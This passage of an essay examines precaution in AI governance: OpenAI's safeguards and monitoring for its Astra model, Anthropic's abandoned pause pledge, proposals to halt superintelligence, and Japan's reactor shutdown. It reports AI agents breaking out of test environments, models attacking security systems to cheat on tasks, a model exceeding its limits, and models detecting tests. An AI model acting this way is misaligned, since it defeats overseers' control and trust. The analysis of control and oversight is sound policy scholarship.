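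GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, although it did no better than its predecessor on competition puzzles and only slightly better at breaking into web applications (90% compared with 87%). OpenAI could no longer point to a missing skill, so it concluded that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "High" level.

The EU court applied roughly this standard of evidence in *Pfizer*, where it accepted scientific data that supported a suspicion without proving it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI responded with safety training, automated monitoring, enforcement against abusers, and a scheme that reserved the most advanced capabilities for trusted users. It released the model, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

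### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI used the same words about a much greater danger, saying it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, was "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI reached its conclusion on 6 August after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and announced it the next day.

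OpenAI isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at about 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Staff who can't do so are expected to pause the activity, which applies the burden-shifting version of precaution on a very small scale.

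OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it escaped from a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

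From then on, OpenAI was guarding against a capability it had confirmed, so the safeguards looked more like prevention than precaution. By acting before it was sure, OpenAI had put some of the controls in place 25 days earlier than it otherwise would have. Those days mattered because OpenAI was still training and testing Astra, and a model with these abilities can do damage before release.

OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other safeguards for requests that got past the model's own training. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. People who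 defend computer systems would lose some of Astra's help, and a regulator using the wide count would have to consider that loss. OpenAI alone decided that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

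Anthropic (2026) said its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company could act on its own doubts, but they made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act too.

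The "cannot rule out" trigger can give a company that already wants to be careful a good reason for restraint, but it does not oblige a rival with a different attitude to risk to follow.

Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured growth and competition over regulation, and said that one company couldn't achieve some of the safeguards it had envisaged alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the world's most capable hackers "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

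Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) develops this into a collective action argument that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the leading models.

Whether a careful company's pause does harm depends on how rivals respond. Suppose its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3%. The pause does harm only if the rival's risk then rises above about 4%, perhaps because the rival can no longer draw on the careful company's research. That is possible, but Anthropic gave no estimate, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It still thought the situation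 likely enough to prepare for, and so used precautionary reasoning to justify giving up a precaution.

The argument is also about total danger rather than what Anthropic owes the people its own models endanger. A general concern for human welfare permits that reasoning. But on Steigleder's account, Anthropic owes each person exposed to the model a sufficient reason for the risk, and it's doubtful that "someone else would have exposed you to a bigger risk" is sufficient.

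Under the new policy, Anthropic now publishes reports on whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. Counting these benefits corrects an omission in frameworks that consider only danger, but it also lets a company accept more danger because it has high hopes for its own product.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases, but only if the model is "highly capable", which roughly means that it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise for the case it rewrote the policy to address, in which a close competitor lacks strong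 safeguards. Pausing in that case used to be mandatory, but Anthropic now says only that it remains free to pause and would strongly consider it.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic can answer that it always described the policy as one it would revise, and that it explained the change publicly before reaching the most dangerous levels. It also replaced some commitments with public goals, and has met at least one early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 it had built an automated system to search for jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule, though Anthropic itself judged whether the system was good enough.

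### Pauses in 2026

After the break-ins by models under test in mid-2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were expensive, but they followed actual break-ins, so they are weaker examples of precaution than the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

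OpenAI then tested whether its models would repeat the behaviour. It gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

Even so, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the new model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A good result for one model is evidently weak evidence about the next. The decision also shows that a company will sometimes give up a release, rather than just add safeguards, without a regulator ordering it to.

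Anthropic announced a more clearly precautionary delay on 30 November. For its next generation of models, it postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a model, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect its weights and improve alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the decision as a pause in releases, but the other accounts make clear that it concerns training.

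Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is some evidence that unilateral restraint is possible despite competition. Investors don't seem to have minded much, since shares in the newly public Anthropic were up 8% after the announcement, though there may have been other reasons for the rise.

### Promises that only the company can enforce

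These decisions partly support the standalone view. The companies acted on incomplete evidence and accepted costs, though no specific legal duty required the earliest safeguards. Their motives were probably mixed. Anthropic said it hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" among developers and influence future laws, and both companies had reasons to fear lawsuits and losing customers. But a regulator needs reliable conduct from companies whatever their motives, and the frameworks are weak at securing it.

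Nobody outside Anthropic could force it to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 or to keep its pledge to pause. The chief executive and the official responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance structure. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as one that lets the trust demand an outside review of a risk report, but the trust can't veto a weaker version.

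Disclosure laws such as SB 53 have added some outside pressure, but Anthropic meets their requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker than the company's scaling policy and contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Amodei replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including aggressive filters on biological information and a delay in releasing its Mythos model. The list is good evidence that Anthropic often chooses caution, but it doesn't address Calvin's complaint about what happens when the company doesn't.

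The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did little to change this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Donald Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can still be useful because employees and the public may learn that a company has ignored its own tests, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company stop.

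A duty owed to the public would supply part of what is missing, because a company couldn't cancel it by amending its own policy. Someone would also need the power to enforce it. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei himself proposed letting regulators block a release, or even the training of a model inside a company, when they judge the risks unacceptable.

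## Proposals to halt development until safety is shown

Under the power Amodei proposed, a regulator would have to find a model's risks unacceptable before it could block anything. Campaigners for a halt instead want nobody to be allowed to build the most powerful systems until there is good reason to think them safe. This is the strongest form of the burden-shifting version of the precautionary principle. Its supporters mostly apply it to superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

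### What four texts ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that should last at least until a broad consensus of scientists expects developers to proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause.

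The Statement doesn't require absolute proof, because scientists can reach a broad consensus without being unanimous or certain. But meeting its two conditions is necessary, not sufficient, so someone who signed it could still oppose superintelligence after both were met. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or which public has to agree.

The British bill is stricter. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee that called for an AI law, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security by neutralising, displacing or getting round the armed forces,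 the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because this definition depends on what a system can do, a developer who proved that its system would never use these abilities would still be committing a crime, and the draft has no clause for lifting the ban.

The draft bill shifts the burden of proof at an earlier stage. It would make it a crime to recklessly disregard the risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would normally have to show that the risk was substantial, but the court would presume this if the work had materially improved a "precursor skill". The draft lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. Had OpenAI built Astra in Britain, the presumption would very likely have applied, because Astra was so much better at hacking than its predecessor. Trying to automate AI research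 would be an offence by itself. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Before prescribing precautions for developers, the home secretary would also have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment", with evidence that the precautions were adequate and restricted no more than the identified threats required. This requirement would not apply to the ban itself. The home secretary would have to review the assessment at least every six months.

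Private members' bills like this one rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government wouldn't support the ban but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for much less. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government back international work on tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI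 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that these tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter proposes no restriction, so nobody has to prove anything yet. Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible choices supports having the option to slow down well, but somebody would still have to decide when to use it.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable system might do. He thought that within six to twelve months, misaligned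 agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposes limiting the pace of AI development rather than halting it. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access and check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek a wider agreement. He believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment research.

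| Text | Who must show what | To whom | How the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named; that superintelligence will be built safely and that the public supports it | Scientists and the public | Not before both conditions hold |
| Superintelligence bill (draft) | Developers who improved a precursor skill, that the risk was not substantial; ministers, that their precautions are adequate and not excessive | Criminal courts; Parliament | Only if Parliament repeals it |
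| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody so far | Nobody so far | No restriction yet |
| Amodei's September essay | Companies, that they have taken enough time over alignment and safeguards | Evaluators inside the company | Model by model, as evaluators confirm this |

### Why the developer should have to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it matters only then. That is why the gaps in the evidence counted against Argentina in *Pulp Mills*. In the release example, if testing is impossible, release and refusal do equally well when the chance that the model is dangerous is about 23%. Suppose the evidence fits any chance from 1% to 60%. If the regulator has to show that the chance is above 23%, it fails, and the company releases the model. If the company has to show that the chance is below 23%, it also fails and cannot release the model, even though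 the evidence and the estimates of harm are the same.

One reason to rule against the developer in such a case is that it holds most of the information. It knows how it trained the model and can run more tests. If ignorance counts in its favour, it has a motive to stay ignorant. This argument relies on uncertainty alone, since it concerns who can most easily reduce it. But it doesn't justify a halt, because a law could instead require companies to run the tests and publish the results.

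Supporters also argue that the harm may be irreversible. A government can lift a mistaken halt, but perhaps nobody could recall a system that has escaped human control. This too is an argument from uncertainty alone. It supports the Statement better than the bill, because the option to resume development is only valuable if people can use it later, and the bill provides no way to do so.

The premise about consent, by contrast, appeals to what developers owe other people. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

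The first two premises explain why the developer is the right party to produce the evidence, but the third explains why it has to satisfy anyone besides itself. A company might plan an experiment that could permanently destroy its own data centre but couldn't hurt anyone else. Although the company knows more about the danger than anyone and the loss would be irreversible, hardly anyone would say that it needs permission. If the experiment might also kill the neighbours, most people would say that it does. A general concern for human welfare would count those deaths too, but it lets large enough benefits outweigh them, so it wouldn't support a rule that forbids the experiment until the company has shown that it is safe.

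The Statement's demand for public support doesn't quite match this duty either. On Steigleder's account of rights, each person exposed has to consent, so a majority can't consent for a minority, nor Americans for Nigerians. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and only 5% supported the fast, unregulated development of the time. This is decent evidence that people haven't agreed to the danger. But if only 5% had objected, they would still have the same complaint. Public support makes more sense as a political condition, through which a community decides what its own government may allow.

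### A proof that nobody can supply

The oldest objection to reversing the burden of proof is that nobody can prove anything completely safe. This is true, but the law can set a threshold short of certainty, as it does for medicines. Amodei, whose proposals are much milder, also concedes that people can never reduce risks to "precisely zero", in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

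A developer may be unable to meet even a moderate safety threshold. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. For example, if none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular reaction, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will have it. A developer would need about 3 million long tasks, all representative of real use and all harmless, to show in the same way that its model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each task. Even that might not be enough, because models can increasingly detect when somebody is testing them.

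Drug regulators accept this limit because they can watch for rarer reactions after a medicine goes on sale and withdraw it if necessary. The developer of a system that might escape control would need a convincing explanation of why it can't or won't do so, rather than a long record of trials. Researchers don't yet understand the inner workings of large models well enough to give such an explanation with much confidence. A strictly applied requirement to show safety would therefore act as a ban until the science improves.

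Supporters can accept this objection. If nobody can give a good reason to think people could control a superintelligence, that seems a fair reason not to build one. The objection is stronger when a government applies the same requirement to ordinary models, because that would keep useful tools off the market for lack of a proof that even the most careful developer could not provide.

Amodei would dispute that the danger is so hard to manage. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. In thezvi's view, this assumes that good practice and moderate caution will be enough, a claim Amodei asserts more than he argues for. The disagreement matters because a company's internal evaluators can check that staff follow a procedure even if the procedure doesn't work.

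### The case for a presumption in favour of innovation

Many opponents of precaution would keep the burden of proof on the regulator. In a 2019 paper, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that restricting AI because of speculative fears would slow its development and adoption. They said countries that did so would lose economic growth, social progress and competitiveness. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that most new technologies will do more good than harm and deal with problems as they arise.

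This presumption is sensible for most software. When a program for screening job applicants turns out to be unfair, its maker can correct it, and the victims can sometimes get compensation. The presumption works badly when the first serious harm could leave no chance to correct the mistake. Castro and McLaughlin wrote before the models that prompted the proposals for a halt, and their argument is strongest against rules that treat all AI as equally dangerous.

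In 2004, the philosopher Max More named the opposite of the burden-shifting version the proactionary principle. It holds that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, so whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof. More wants regulators to count the opportunities a restriction destroys as fully as the harms it prevents, which in effect requires the wide count. He would prioritise more certain threats over less certain ones, which favours the AI companies, but also irreversible effects over temporary ones, which does not favour them.

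More's principle has much the same structure as the Wingspread formula but puts the burden of proof on the other side. His default rests on a claim about what governments owe people who want to try things, while the campaigners' default rests largely on a claim about what developers owe the people they endanger. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer either default. Steigleder recognises both claims, but he does not accept that the freedom to take risks justifies endangering large numbers of people without a special reason.

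The Trump administration's objections are mostly about growth and national power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance argued that "pro-growth AI policies" were in America's interest. He also warned that large companies often call for safety rules that would keep out their competitors. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green (2025), in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, reply that anyone who takes market fairness seriously should also ask whether a few companies ought to dominate AI. Vance's suspicion is reasonable for a plan in which the leading companies set the standards, as they might under Amodei's proposal. It has much less force against a ban on superintelligence, because the leading companies would have to stop first.

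Competition with other countries is the stronger objection. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem among the companies, where each would prefer that everyone slow down but fears doing so alone.

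If one country halted development and its rivals continued, its people might be no safer. A duty to prevent harm doesn't obviously require a halt that wouldn't prevent any, so the case for a national ban depends on whether other countries would follow. The British draft partly reflects this. It applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, but it would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

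### Deaths after Japan shut down its reactors

Opponents of precaution often speak of its victims in general terms. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi tried to count some of the victims of Japan's precautions after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Japan's other reactors went offline as they reached their routine inspections, and most could not restart until their operators had satisfied new safety requirements, which came close to reversing the burden of proof. No reactor in the country was running between September 2013 and August 2015.

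Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. The increases varied because some regions had depended on nuclear power much more than others. Neidell and his colleagues used this variation to estimate, in 21 large cities, how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and whether very cold weather then killed more people where prices had risen most. Such a link is plausible because people who can't afford to heat their homes are more likely to die in a cold spell, especially if they are old.

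*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper, concluded that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima nuclear accident caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 Japanese cities from 2011 to 2014. That was slightly more than the 1,232 deaths it attributed to the accident itself, nearly all from the evacuation rather than radiation. The 21 cities had about 28% of Japan's population, so if people elsewhere reacted in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600 (1,280/0.28).

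The *Journal of Health Economics* published a revised version in 2021 as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*. The new title doesn't mention the precautionary principle. The abstract still reports more deaths in very cold weather, but no longer compares them with the deaths from the accident.

That comparison was the weakest part of the argument. Evacuating people was itself a precaution, so the working paper largely compared deaths from one precaution with deaths from another. Judging the shutdown would require comparing its deaths with those from a second accident it might have prevented, and nobody knows how likely that accident was. The price rises also had other causes, including the cost of imported gas and a weaker yen. At the same time, the government was urging people to save electricity, and the economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns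 increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. On the other hand, the 1,280 deaths don't include those from the extra air pollution from fossil fuels, so the full toll of the shutdown may have been higher.

### Would a duty have made regulators count them?

A rule that covered only nuclear accidents would leave out the people in cold homes, much as the narrow count leaves out the patients whom a new AI model might save. Sunstein's complaint that precautions create risks applies here. A duty to prevent harm would cover the people in cold homes, at least if the government owed it to everyone under its protection. They were as entitled to protection as those living near a reactor, and the state's own decision had helped to put them in danger. A narrower duty not to harm might also cover them, though a safety rule leads to winter deaths only indirectly, through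 power companies' prices and people's own decisions about heating.

The government could hardly have known the number in advance, but it knew that replacing nuclear power would make electricity more expensive, and doctors have long known that cold homes kill. These facts were at least a plausible indication of danger, so a government that took precaution seriously should have applied it to the shutdown as well.

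Japan could have taken these deaths into account and still kept its reactors off, while helping poor and elderly people with their heating bills. That would have protected both groups. The duty to prevent harm would have made the government look for such a measure, which it could easily have missed by only comparing running the reactors with stopping them.

It also matters who owes the duty. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, set up in 2012, judges whether reactors are safe, and it would be a worse regulator if it relaxed its standards whenever electricity became expensive. The duty to count deaths from cold belonged to the government as a whole. An AI regulator with a mandate only to prevent catastrophes would likewise have no reason to consider patients who might die during a halt. A legislature would have to tell it to consider them or keep that decision for itself. Their deaths would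 be much harder to estimate reliably than Japan's deaths from cold, because nobody can compare regions that have a future medicine with regions that don't. That uncertainty doesn't weaken the patients' claim to consideration.

### Ten principles and no burden of proof

In December 2026, leading AI companies endorsed a much milder form of caution, the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI. King Charles had brought about 60 people from the technology industry and elsewhere to Dumfries House in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions and published the principles on 4 December.

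King Charles and tech leaders set out principles for AI, one of which is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The document asks for strict tests before companies deploy new models, and for more investment in ways to detect, measure and limit the risks as AI increasingly trains itself, according to an AFP story in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. It says developers must address "potential existential risks", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. It also calls for international red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. Unlike the Statement, it acknowledges that excessive caution might sacrifice benefits, since it describes AI as an essential engine of human progress.

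The principles don't require anyone to prove anything. If a company tests its model and the results are unclear, they call for prudence but don't specify whether it may go ahead. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". They have no reporting requirement and no means of enforcement, and although the companies helped to write them, none has formally signed, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). This makes them a very mild precaution, closer to the permissive version of the precautionary principle than to the burden-shifting one.

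Even so, they show some agreement about the direction. At the launch, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right", quoted in LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. Campaigners for a halt would agree, but they would not let developers decide how much time that takes. Any stronger commitment would have to come from governments. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street. He hopes that leaders will ratify it in Manchester in November 2027.
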